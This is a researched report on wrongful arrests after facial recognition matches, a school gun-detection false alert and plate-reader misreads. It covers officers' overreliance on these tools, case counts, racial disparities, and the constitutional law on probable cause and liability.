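| Jason Killinger, Reno | "100 percent" watchlist match | Valid license in his name; four-inch height difference | Within minutes, but the officer discounted it |
| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach | "93% match" | Home more than 300 miles away; facial scar | By his account, he told the investigator months before the arrest |
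| Trevis Williams, New York | Face match from a blurry image | Eight inches taller than the man described | After the arrest |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo | Match to the picture on a fake ID | Home more than 1,000 miles away; different build and tattoos, her lawyers say | Her lawyer supplied bank records after five months |
| Chrisanna Elser, Bow Mar | Her truck in town near the time of a theft | Recordings from the truck | The sergeant declined to look; his chief voided the summons 18 days later |
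| Hugo Parra, San Diego | A red Alfa Romeo | Timestamp five miles from the crime, his lawyer says | After the arrest; he spent nearly a month in jail |
| Kimberly Yadon, Gunnison | Stolen-vehicle alert | No record at dispatch | Before the stop, which went ahead |

Innocent people always have some facts in their favor, and these are easier to spot afterward, but in these cases officers could have checked several of them in minutes.

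The cases of Killinger and Yadon are the clearest evidence of overreliance, because the officers knew a fact that contradicted the match and went ahead anyway. Dillon's case belongs with them if his account of the phone call is accurate. In the other cases, police seem not to have made the comparison, or refused to. They may have thought the match made it unnecessary, which would be overreliance, or they may just have done a poor job. The officers at Woodruff's door were also carrying out a judge's warrant, so they were deferring at least partly to the court.

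### The snack bag in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a system that searches camera images for guns. It doesn't compare faces or read license plates, but it is a good test of whether a human check is enough, because several people checked one of its results.

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged an object in his hand as a possible gun. Omnilert's human reviewers missed the error and passed the alert on, according to a complaint that Allen and three other students later filed. Their lawyers summarize the complaint in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*.

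Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's director of school safety, a school safety manager and a safety facilitator from the county police had reviewed and canceled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

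Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the chip bag. The complaint says officers forced all four students to their knees and handcuffed them.

In the review that the district relied on, three people looked at the image and reached the right answer within two minutes, 17 minutes before police arrived. But their decision did not stop others from acting on the original alert.

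Maryland's inspector general for education later determined that the principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture of the student's hand on a phone. The inspector general found that enlarging the picture could have hidden the text that canceled the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

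This is weaker evidence of overreliance than the Reno arrest, because the principal looked at the picture and tried to check. Fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts staff had received since 2023 had required a call to the police. But even a small chance of a gun outside a school justifies acting, since dismissing a real gun would have been a far worse mistake than responding to a false alert. The principal may have seen a gun in an ambiguous hand because the message had suggested one, as the labels did in the face experiments. But the three reviewers who canceled the alert had received the same suggestion.

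The design of the process probably mattered more than anyone's trust in the software. The alert went to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the police. If any one of them can set off a police response, every extra recipient adds a chance of error. Let n be the number of recipients and m the chance that each of them, acting separately, believes a false alert and calls for help:

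P(police respond to a false alert) = 1 − (1 − m)^n

Adding human checks makes a system safer only if one person's rejection can stop the response. Suppose instead that any recipient of an alert can call the police, and that an image would convince one in a hundred to do so. The chance of a needless response is 1 percent with one recipient and about 14 percent with fifteen. The inputs are invented, and not every recipient would call the police, but the inspector general also recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

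As far as they knew, the officers who drew their guns were not deferring to software either. They were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, which no longer included the facts that it came from an automated alert and that reviewers had rejected the alert. In another Maryland county's case, a face search result similarly came to be treated as an apparent suspect. If the officers had known both facts about the alert, they could have approached the students with far less force.

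School officials said at the time that the system had worked as intended. The district later retrained administrators and said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had received the earlier training the district described, because nobody supplied attendance logs.

Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the false alert on the light on the bag, while the inspector general pointed to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The inspector general concluded that the system had shown no racial bias, because it analyzes objects and takes no account of race. That design does not establish whether false alerts fall equally on Black and white students. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part, and questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

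The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. They say in their complaint that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to Griffith (2026) in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*. As of early December, no court was known to have ruled on the suit.

### Would careless police have made the same mistakes anyway?

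Police arrested innocent people on the word of mistaken witnesses and bad informants long before they had this software. Most of the checks officers skipped in these cases were routine. The software may merely have happened to be present in ordinary careless investigations.

In an experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label from a human swayed volunteers as much as one from a computer, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than said they distrusted the computer's. People may be influenced by any prior answer, in which case a colleague's confident remark could mislead a detective just as badly. The Detroit examiner who chose Robert Williams from ninth place on the candidate list also did not defer to the software's ranking.

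Careless police work does little harm until police have a name. Lipps, Reid, Dillon and Kimberlee Williams lived hundreds of miles from the crimes, and no witness or informant had mentioned them. Without a face search, a careless detective would probably have had no suspect, or a different one. So the software can help cause a wrongful arrest even when nobody trusts it too much.

Face searches also make the usual shortcuts, such as judging a suspect by his photograph, more dangerous. A man whom an informant names out of spite will seldom look like the culprit, so a glance at his photograph may be enough to clear him. A face search picks out people who look like the culprit, so a glance is much less likely to clear an innocent person it returns.

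Some officers also gave the software as their reason. Jager did so on his body camera, and others in police records that described a match as certain. Carelessness alone doesn't explain these statements, although an officer who has already decided to make an arrest may cite whatever sounds most certain.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how often detectives checked alibis in investigations that began with a face search and in similar ones that began with a tip. The Washington Post's tally of skipped checks in eight wrongful arrests has no comparison group. The closest comparison is between Fargo and West Fargo, whose detectives had the same search result for Lipps and made opposite decisions, though in separate incidents.

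## How often it happens, to whom, and against what benefit

Published counts of wrongful arrests after a false face match range from seven to more than two dozen. The counts differ mostly because of when each list was made and which cases its makers knew about, and none of them is an estimate of how often such arrests happen.

### What gets a case onto a list

A case counts as documented only if police arrest someone after a face match and somebody outside the police finds out about the match. Dropped charges or other evidence must also show that the person was innocent, and the person, a lawyer or a reporter must make the story public.

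By 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests. The Washington Post's January 2025 investigation counted eight, including two that its reporters were the first to report. FAS researchers gave "at least nine" as of March 2026, but that was already too low. Jacksonville television had reported Robert Dillon's arrest in July 2025, Jason Killinger had sued that month, and the FAS researchers describe Angela Lipps's case. Those three and the Post's eight make eleven.

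In April 2026 Yu and Wessler listed fourteen people, and in June the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gave fifteen. Biometric Update called Dillon the fifteenth, but he was already on the April list. The person added in June is almost certainly Jalil Richardson, whose case had become public the week before. News4JAX (2026) reported that Dillon's lawyers counted "more than two dozen" since 2019, but their complaint gives fifteen.

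At least three more people belong on the list. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over check fraud in July 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's *Alleged Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement*. He is among the Post's eight but not the ACLU's fourteen. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, accused Alain Vizcay Osorio of check fraud as well. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported in November that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The third is the Jacksonville father known as Nick.

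That brings the count to eighteen. Harvey Murphy, the man accused of the Houston sunglasses robbery, would be a nineteenth. A private company's match led to his arrest, but one also led to Killinger's, and the ACLU counts Killinger. The AI Incident Database's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Software Causes Wrongful Arrests Without Defendant Knowledge* also includes Francisco Arteaga, whom the ACLU does not list and who spent four years in detention in New Jersey after what it describes as a misidentification in 2019.

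Adding Vernau's and Osorio's arrests to the ACLU's list and leaving out Richardson's and Nick's gives one or two arrests a year from 2019 to 2023, four in 2024 and three in 2025. The rise could mean that police are making more of these mistakes, that they are running more searches, or that lawyers and reporters have learned to ask about the searches. The counts for recent years will probably grow, because cases surface slowly. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and the ACLU publicized her case almost five years later.

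### Why the true number is higher

Most police departments do not have to disclose that they used the software, so the Post called its eight cases "probably a small sample of the problem" (quoted in Newser's *A Growing Problem*, 2025). An earlier Post investigation, *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), found that hundreds of Americans had been arrested after a face search and that many never learned of the search.

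Miami police ran 2,500 facial recognition searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, and told fewer than 7 percent of the defendants about the searches, according to the AI Incident Database. The department has acknowledged that in many cases it may not have told prosecutors either. According to the Online Journalism Awards entry for the Post's work, police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by asking neighboring agencies to run searches for them. The department that makes an arrest may therefore have no search of its own on record.

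Dividing the eighteen known cases by Miami's 7 percent would give a poor estimate of the total, about 260, because Miami is one city and an innocent person with a good lawyer has more reason than most defendants to find out where the accusation came from. Still, if even half of the wrongly arrested never find out, the known cases are at most half of the total.

Some misidentifications go uncounted even when the defendant learns that police used facial recognition. Prosecutors can drop a charge without saying why, and a person just released from jail may not want to pursue the matter. If a misidentified defendant takes a plea bargain, as Nijeer Parks considered doing, the identification appears correct in the records.

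Clearing an innocent person's record can also hide the mistake. The State Attorney's Office in Jacksonville told Action News Jax that it had found two cases, Richardson's and Dillon's, in which the sheriff's face searches helped identify the wrong suspect. Payne reported a third, Nick's, in September 2026. A judge had ordered Nick's case expunged, which may be why prosecutors had not counted it.

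### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

The number that would settle much of the argument is a simple fraction:

wrongful arrest rate = (innocent people arrested after a face match) / (all people arrested after a face match)

The known cases give a minimum for the number of people wrongly arrested, but almost no department publishes how many arrests it has made using facial recognition, so the error rate can't be calculated. New York's police made 2,878 arrests in their first five years with the technology, according to FAS researchers, or about 575 a year. If one in a hundred of those arrests was of the wrong person, that would be 29 people, more than all the known cases in the country combined. But the published total doesn't show whether the share was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

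Miami's figures also include outcomes. About one search in 13 led to an arrest, and 50 of the 186 arrests had led to convictions. If Vernau's arrest is among the 186 and he was the only innocent person, about half a percent of those arrested were innocent. If everyone without a conviction was innocent, the share was 73 percent. Neither is likely. Cases without convictions are often still pending or fell apart because a victim stopped cooperating, and a few of the 50 convictions could be wrong. But the published numbers are consistent with any share in between.

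An audit could narrow this range at modest cost. If a city drew 300 of these arrests at random, had someone outside the police check each identification against independent evidence, and found no mistakes, it could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 1 percent. Like the face recognition lists, the Institute for Justice's list of plate reader errors records failures without the total needed to calculate an error rate.

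### Who the known victims are

Most of the fourteen people on the ACLU's April 2026 list are Black. Two years earlier, nearly all of the seven people on the list were Black. By September 2023, at least five Black people had sued over such arrests, three of them in Detroit, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023). Richardson is also Black, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘I Lost Everything’*. Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams are white, and their cases became public after mid-2025.

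Black people make up roughly one in seven Americans, so they are heavily overrepresented among the documented misidentifications. One likely reason is that false match rates are higher for Black faces. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU gave Action News Jax another reason: cameras capture darker skin poorly in low light. The Jacksonville sheriff's office does not accept that the software treats people differently by skin color, Futurism reported.

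The victims' racial makeup can't settle that dispute, because it also depends on whom police search for. Three of the early cases came from Detroit, where about three quarters of residents are Black. Software that was equally inaccurate for every race would still have produced mostly Black victims there. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know the race of everyone whose picture police searched and how often each group's matches were wrong. Innocent people in a group that police search for more often face more risk, whether or not the software works differently for them.

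### A study of 1,136 cities

Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared cities instead of individual cases. Using federal data on police departments, arrests and population for 1,136 US cities in 2016, they found that racial disparities in arrests were greater where police used facial recognition. Use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people, and arrests of adults accounted for most of the difference.

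Cities that buy such software differ from those that don't, so a plain comparison would mislead. The researchers used a doubly robust propensity score model, which works in two parts. One part estimates e, the chance that a city with given characteristics uses the technology. The other predicts its arrest rate with the technology (m₁) and without it (m₀). With Y as the actual arrest rate, and D equal to 1 for cities that use the technology and 0 for the rest, the standard form of the estimate is:

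effect = average of [ m₁ − m₀ + D(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − D)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e) ]

The first two terms are the predicted difference. The other two correct it using the gap between each city's actual and predicted arrest rates, with extra weight on cities whose decision to buy or not buy was unusual for their type. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right, but only if the data include everything that affects both the purchase and the arrests. For example, two cities might have the same size, poverty and crime, but one has a chief who favors aggressive street enforcement and buys every new tool. That city will tend to have both the software and more arrests of Black residents, even if the software sits unused, and census data don't include the chief's preferences.

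The small number of arrests from face searches is another reason to doubt that face matches caused the gap. New York police make about 575 such arrests a year out of hundreds of thousands, so even if every one were of a Black person, the citywide rate would barely move. It is also hard to see how a tool for finding suspects would lower arrests of white people, unless it drew detectives away from other cases. The result is better evidence about the kind of department that had adopted the technology by 2016 than about what the software did there.

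The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether disparities grew after a city started using the software. Its data also predate most of the software's recent gains in accuracy. And it counts all arrests, most of them presumably of the right person, so it measures something different from the ACLU's list. Johnson and colleagues conclude that departments need policies and supervision that guide, and sometimes restrict, how officers use the technology, which would be sensible whatever caused the disparities.

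### Jail, work and money

The records are uneven, but they show how much the harm varies from case to case.

| Person | Time in custody | Other losses on record | Money received or sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Gatlin | 16 months (17 according to FAS) | Two years to clear his name | |
| Kimberlee Williams | 6 months | Job | |
| Angela Lipps | 163 days | Home, car, dog | Suing for $10 million |
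| Jalil Richardson | 83 days | Job, home, car, custody of two children | |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | More than two weeks | | Suing |
| Nijeer Parks | 10 days | | Sued |
| Randal Reid | 6 days | | $200,000 settlement |
| Jason Vernau | 3 days | | |
| Michael Oliver | 3 days | | |
| Robert Williams | About 30 hours | | $300,000 settlement |
| Porcha Woodruff | 11 hours | | Lawsuit failed |
| Jason Killinger | 11 hours | Strained shoulders, bruised wrists, $1,800 for a lawyer | Undisclosed settlement with the casino; suing the officer and city |
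| Robert Dillon | One night | Income; pledged his truck's title for bond | Suing |

The AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* reports Osorio's time in jail, and Biometric Update reports Reid's settlement. The Post reported a second settlement of $300,000, by another department.

The people in the table spent about 950 days in custody in total, and the first four account for more than nine tenths of that. Three of those four were arrested on warrants from another state. Richardson spent 33 days in a Charlotte jail before officers took him to Florida, where he was held for another 50, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Timecards showed he was at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away, at the time of the crime. Reid, arrested in Georgia, was told only that he had to wait for Louisiana to collect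 him.

When a search of a national photo gallery returns a lookalike from another state, that person can spend weeks in jail awaiting extradition because of a mistake that one phone call might have fixed. A suspect who can't pay bond waits longer.

Jail leads to other losses. Richardson lost his income, and with it his home and car. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reported that he also lost custody of two of his children. The Maryland authorities released Kimberlee Williams onto the street in mid-December with no phone or money, halfway across the country from her family. All eight people in The Washington Post's investigation described lasting damage, such as lost jobs, strained relationships and missed payments on homes and cars. Some had sent their children to counseling after the children watched the arrest. The Post reported that prosecutors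 dropped all eight cases, but only after the suspects had fought to clear their names.

An accusation can continue to affect people after their case ends. Dillon's arrest record is gone, but his mugshot is still online, and people in his town ask him about the child he was accused of trying to lure. Nick, who lost his freedom for a time and $45,000 because of a wrongful arrest, found that a police report still existed after the judge ordered it expunged. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that his family called the arrest "life-ruining" and that the deputy responsible is not on the local list of unreliable officers.

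### The case for the technology

Police defend the software mainly by pointing to crimes it has helped them solve. Besides New York's 2,878 arrests, FAS researchers list several successes involving children. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and others have used it to identify refugee children separated from their families. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children uses a tool called Spotlight, which includes face recognition, to find child victims of sex trafficking. In 2023 the center and the FBI identified or arrested 68 trafficking suspects, though it is unclear how many of them a face match helped to find.

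These benefits are serious, since a child whom police find through a face search may have had no other way home. An error in these searches also usually does less harm than one in a criminal case, because a parent can see that the child isn't theirs and nobody goes to jail over a wrong match. So the missing-children figures support using face searches to find missing children more than they support arresting people on a match.

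Arrest totals are weaker evidence because they count the wrongly arrested along with the guilty and don't show how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway. In Miami, about one search in 50 ended in a conviction, not counting cases that were still open. If even a third of those convictions would not have happened without the search, that is still a decent return on a few minutes' work. A quick lead is worth more to a department with too few detectives. Scientific American reported that LaToya Cantrell, then mayor of New Orleans, praised the technology's ability to help solve crimes at a time when police were short of staff.

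Defenders can also argue that eighteen known mistakes in seven years are very few for such a widely used tool. Police ran two million searches on Clearview alone in one recent year, which at Miami's ratio would have led to about 150,000 arrests. If the true figure were only a tenth of that, because many searches repeat or lead to nothing, and one arrest in a thousand were of the wrong person, there would be 15 wrongful arrests a year. That is nearly as many as all the lists have found since 2019. The known cases are compatible with a low error rate, or with a much higher one hidden by secrecy. Police departments hold the records that could show which is true.

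Witnesses also make many mistakes, and good software is much better at comparing strangers' faces. Students in the Notre Dame experiment picked an innocent person from at least 40 percent of the lineups that did not include the culprit. The best program in federal tests picked the wrong person in 0.3 percent of searches, although it had clear booking photos and a match threshold. A good match from a clear picture would often be a better guide for police than a stranger's memory.

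In at least eight of the eighteen known cases, police used both facial recognition and an eyewitness, and built the lineup around the software's match. The software's lower error rate per comparison does not make up for that, because it makes millions of comparisons for every one a witness makes.

The industry's remaining defense is that officers are to blame. Biometric Update summarized the Post's findings as showing that police, not the software, make the arrests. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, calls face recognition a small piece of an investigation. Both are largely right about where the failures happened, which helps the case for keeping the technology. It also means police could prevent many of these arrests without giving up the searches, since a detective who checks a timecard still has the lead. If police had to find independent evidence, they would lose only the cases in which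 the match is correct and no other evidence can be found. Miami's figures do not show how many of its 50 convictions were cases like that.

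## What the law requires before an arrest

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, and an arrest is a seizure. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that a reasonable seizure ordinarily requires a warrant supported by probable cause. Police can make many arrests without a warrant, as Officer Richard Jager did in Reno, but they still need probable cause. The Supreme Court describes probable cause as a fair probability, judged from everything the officer knew at the time, and has refused to attach a percentage to it.

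### A face match and nothing else

In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of check fraud. Osorio says the detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied solely on a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the check. He then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, which means bringing a criminal case without probable cause.

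Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on November 6, 2026. According to ID Tech, which drew on a Reuters report, the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

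Kilmer had obtained a warrant, but it did not protect him. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he went from the bank's image to identifying Osorio as the man with the check.

The ruling came early in the case. A judge who is asked to dismiss a suit assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Kilmer can still produce evidence that he did more than run a search. Other federal courts may follow Meredith's reasoning but don't have to. No appeal or further ruling was known as of early December 2026.

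Meredith's phrase overstates what the software does. A face search only finds resemblances, and the detective is the one who concludes that someone committed a crime.

Police can argue that a strong match should be enough for an arrest. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), officers found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom would say whose it was. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of them, reasoning that police had probable cause against any or all three. If a one-in-three chance is enough, some face matches are enough too. Under the assumptions used earlier, a match from a poor still could be right 88 percent of the time if there is an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery.

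But the Court found it reasonable to infer that the men in the car were in business together, rather than calculating a one-in-three chance for each. A face search does not support that inference about the strangers on a candidate list. The 88 percent figure also falls steeply if the gallery is less likely to include the culprit, and a detective seldom knows how likely that is.

*Plausible Cause*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, objects to the numerical approach. It argues that probable cause requires police to explain why the facts point to wrongdoing, and that a judge must be able to examine the explanation. A detective who can report only that a program returned a name can offer little explanation.

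The strongest argument for treating a face recognition match as probable cause is probably the comparison to drug dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an alert from a dog that has done well in controlled tests can supply probable cause, even though a dog can't be cross-examined, unless the defendant shows a reason to doubt the alert. Federal testers have examined face recognition programs much more thoroughly than anyone examines most dogs. But police use the programs in ways that weaken the comparison. A good dog does not alert to a car without drugs, while a search with no minimum match score returns somebody every time, even when the right person is not in the database. Accuracy on booking photos is also weak evidence of accuracy on a still from a bank's ceiling camera.

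A murder case in Ohio shows that even a correct facial recognition match can fail to establish probable cause. Police thought a man on street cameras looked like the shooter. He had walked into a convenience store, where another camera recorded his face at the register, and a Clearview search gave them the name Tolbert. Detective Michael Legg testified that the shooter had the same "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. The trial judge ruled that police lacked probable cause and threw out evidence from the police search that followed.

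The match may well have identified the right shopper, but police lacked good evidence that the shopper was the shooter, and even perfectly accurate software could not have supplied it. Prosecutors could answer that build, clothes and gait, seen close to the scene, amount to more than a face match alone, which is a fair point if the resemblance was specific. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers defended the ruling on appeal in its *Ohio v. Tolbert Brief*. No outcome of the appeal had been found by early December 2026.

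### When a witness has picked the suspect

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Her case was much like Osorio's, except that the victim had picked her photograph from a lineup. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), issued on August 5, ended her suit against the detective, LaShauntia Oliver. (Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2019, is a different person.) Summary judgment means that the judge saw no dispute of fact that needed a jury. The city had left the case by agreement nine months earlier.

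Judge Judith Levy dismissed the suit even though she found what had happened to Woodruff "troubling for many reasons", according to Michigan Public (2025).

Oliver's side had conceded that a face search cannot by itself produce probable cause, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported Woodruff. So the dispute was about the lineup. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose precedents bind trial judges in both Michigan and Kentucky, generally lets officers base an arrest on an eyewitness's identification unless they have an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. Oliver had an identification from the victim, but by Osorio's account Kilmer had no identification from any witness.

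The ACLU argued that Oliver did have reason to doubt the victim's pick, because a suspect whom software chose for her resemblance to the culprit stands out from the fillers. On that view the pick was unreliable, and a judge should disregard it when assessing probable cause.

An officer in Oliver's position could argue that in 2023 no court had told detectives that a lineup after a face search was different from other lineups. That argument is strong in a lawsuit for damages, which depends on what a reasonable officer would have known. She could also argue that victims have always identified people whom police suspected because of their looks, such as someone who resembled a sketch. That argument is weaker, because police did not find those suspects by searching millions of photographs.

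According to the ACLU, Oliver testified that she realized Woodruff's arrest was a mistake when she first saw her in custody. This does not count against Oliver on the question of probable cause, because a court looks at what the officer knew when the warrant was sought and carried out.

The two rulings are consistent, but they give detectives an odd incentive to run lineups. A lineup built on a false match may add little evidence, as the Notre Dame experiment found with its largest gallery, but it still adds a great deal of legal protection. No appeals court was known to have changed the Woodruff ruling by early December 2026.

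### What the judge was not told

A warrant's validity depends on the sworn statement supporting it. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that defendants can challenge that statement if they can show that the officer included a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The judge then removes the false part, and the warrant is void if the rest does not amount to probable cause. Lower courts apply a similar test to omissions, adding the missing fact and asking whether the statement would still amount to probable cause. They also use this test in lawsuits for damages.

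By Osorio's account, almost nothing would remain in his case once the missing facts were added, because the one piece of evidence would be a search result that his own police department treats only as a lead.

Robert Dillon's case in Florida is harder. His lawyers say the investigator did not tell the judge that Dillon lived in Fort Myers or that the restaurant manager knew the culprit as a regular customer. If the application had included both facts, it would still have had a witness who was "100% percent sure", but it would also have shown that Dillon lived more than 300 miles from a restaurant where the culprit was a regular. A judge could reasonably have asked for more evidence. The investigator's lawyers can argue that a judge would have signed the warrant anyway. Leaving out a fact doesn't void a warrant if including it would not have changed the decision, even if a fair-minded officer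 would have mentioned it.

Robert Williams's lawsuit in Detroit similarly alleged that the detective's omissions misled the magistrate, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In Randal Reid's case, the sworn statement attributed a Clearview result to a "credible source", which was closer to an outright falsehood than an omission.

An honest or negligent mistake does not void a warrant under *Franks*. Fargo detectives misunderstood which picture West Fargo's software had matched to Angela Lipps. If the misunderstanding was sincere, it was at most negligent. To void the warrant, Lipps's lawyers would have to show recklessness, perhaps by arguing that one question to West Fargo would have revealed the error.

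The law also allows fairly wide latitude after an arrest on a valid warrant. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), police jailed a man whose brother had used his identity during an earlier arrest. He protested for days that they had the wrong man. The Supreme Court held that a three-day detention over a holiday weekend did not violate the Constitution, but said that protests of innocence would count for more as time passed. Lipps was in jail much longer, for 163 days.

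### Plate alerts and drawn guns

The leading case on a misread license plate began in San Francisco one night in March 2009, when a camera on a patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The misread number matched a stolen gray GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The officers in the patrol car had a prisoner with them, so they radioed the alert to other officers. A sergeant found the Lexus and followed it but did not read the plate himself. Several officers then stopped Green at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her.

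In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed a trial judge's ruling for the police. It held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable, since the department knew its cameras made mistakes and told officers to verify an alert before acting on it. A jury could also find that the officers' use of guns and handcuffs had turned the stop into an arrest without probable cause. The sergeant, who had not confirmed the plate, said he had relied on the other officers to do so. They had not confirmed it either, and the court thought a jury should decide whether his reliance was reasonable.

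The court said that suspecting the car was stolen was not enough to show that Green was dangerous. Police can reasonably respond that some drivers of stolen cars flee or fight, and that an officer who finds this out too late may be killed. That risk justifies caution once an officer has good grounds to think a car is stolen, but it is no reason to skip the check that would establish those grounds. In Green's case, that check meant looking at the license plate of the car the sergeant was driving behind.

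The decision binds federal courts in California, Washington and Nevada, among other states, but not those in Arkansas, Ohio or Colorado, where officers also stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after misreads. Courts there judge force by what a reasonable officer would have done with the facts known at the time.

When the camera reads the plate correctly, police have a stronger legal basis for a stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld a deputy's stop of a truck whose registered owner had lost his license, on the commonsense assumption that the owner was probably driving. The assumption fails if the officer learns something that contradicts it, such as that the driver is clearly the wrong age. The officer who stopped Kyle Dausman a second time over another man's warrant recognized him and let him go, which is what *Glover* would require.

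An officer who receives an alert from another department cannot see why the plate is on the list. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed police to stop a man based on a flyer from a neighboring department, as long as the issuing department had reasonable suspicion. If it had none, the stop is unlawful, but the officers who relied on the flyer may have a good defense. On that reasoning, Brookfield's officers are in a better legal position than Milwaukee's over the second stop of Amber Newell, because Milwaukee had failed to delete the alert.

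*Herring v. United States* (2009), often cited on database errors, protects police less than people tend to assume. An Alabama investigator arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant that a neighboring county's computer listed as active, though a court had recalled it five months earlier. By the time the clerk called back to report the error, the investigator had found drugs and a pistol. The Supreme Court assumed that the arrest was unconstitutional but, by five votes to four, let prosecutors use the evidence because the mistake was isolated carelessness by someone remote from the arrest.

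*Herring* allowed the evidence at trial but did not make the arrest lawful. The Court left room for a different result if police were reckless in keeping their records or if the errors were systemic. A defense lawyer making that argument could cite the Los Angeles inspector general's count of 161 alerts in two months on cars that weren't stolen. The argument would not help an innocent driver like Newell, who has no evidence to exclude and would have to sue for damages.

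Judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to search stored plate readings. In the fall of 2026, a federal judge ruled that a warrantless Flock search had violated a driver's rights and called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). Flock points to more than 40 courts that have upheld plate readers. A warrant requirement would probably have helped Chrisanna Elser more than it would have helped Green, because a sergeant looked up Elser's trips through Bow Mar, while a camera read Green's plate as she drove past.

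### Who pays

An officer who violates somebody's constitutional rights can be sued personally under a federal civil rights law from 1871. Qualified immunity protects the officer unless the right was clearly established at the time, which usually means earlier court decisions had made clear that similar conduct was unlawful. Courts may decide whether the right was clearly established without deciding whether the officer violated it.

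The ACLU warned Judge Levy that if a court says only that the law on face matches was unclear at the time of an arrest, the law stays unclear and the next officer is immune as well. The group asked Levy to rule on probable cause before immunity, because earlier suits of this kind had settled or not reached that question. Judges have a decent reason to avoid ruling more broadly than a case requires, but here the people harmed by that restraint are those who have not been arrested yet.

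Meredith avoided the loop in Osorio's case by treating the rule as already clear. Police needed more than a guess to make an arrest long before software existed, so in his view no earlier case about facial recognition was necessary. Kilmer's view is that an officer can't be expected to know how a court will classify a new kind of evidence. That argument is weaker for a match alone than for a match plus a lineup, particularly if the officer's department had told him a match was only a lead. Breaking department policy doesn't by itself violate the Constitution, but it makes it harder for the officer to claim surprise.

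A signed warrant also protects officers. The Supreme Court has called a judge's approval the clearest sign that an officer acted reasonably, unless the application was so weak that no competent officer would have made it or the officer misled the judge. Fargo's former police chief made a similar point when he noted that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the Lipps case.

A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it is not automatically liable for what its employees do. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a plaintiff has to show that the violation came from the city's own policy or from a custom so settled that it amounts to one. Detroit relied on this rule in a motion against Michael Oliver, arguing that he had proved no such custom (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*). The city withdrew the motion in March 2024 and settled that August for $110,000.

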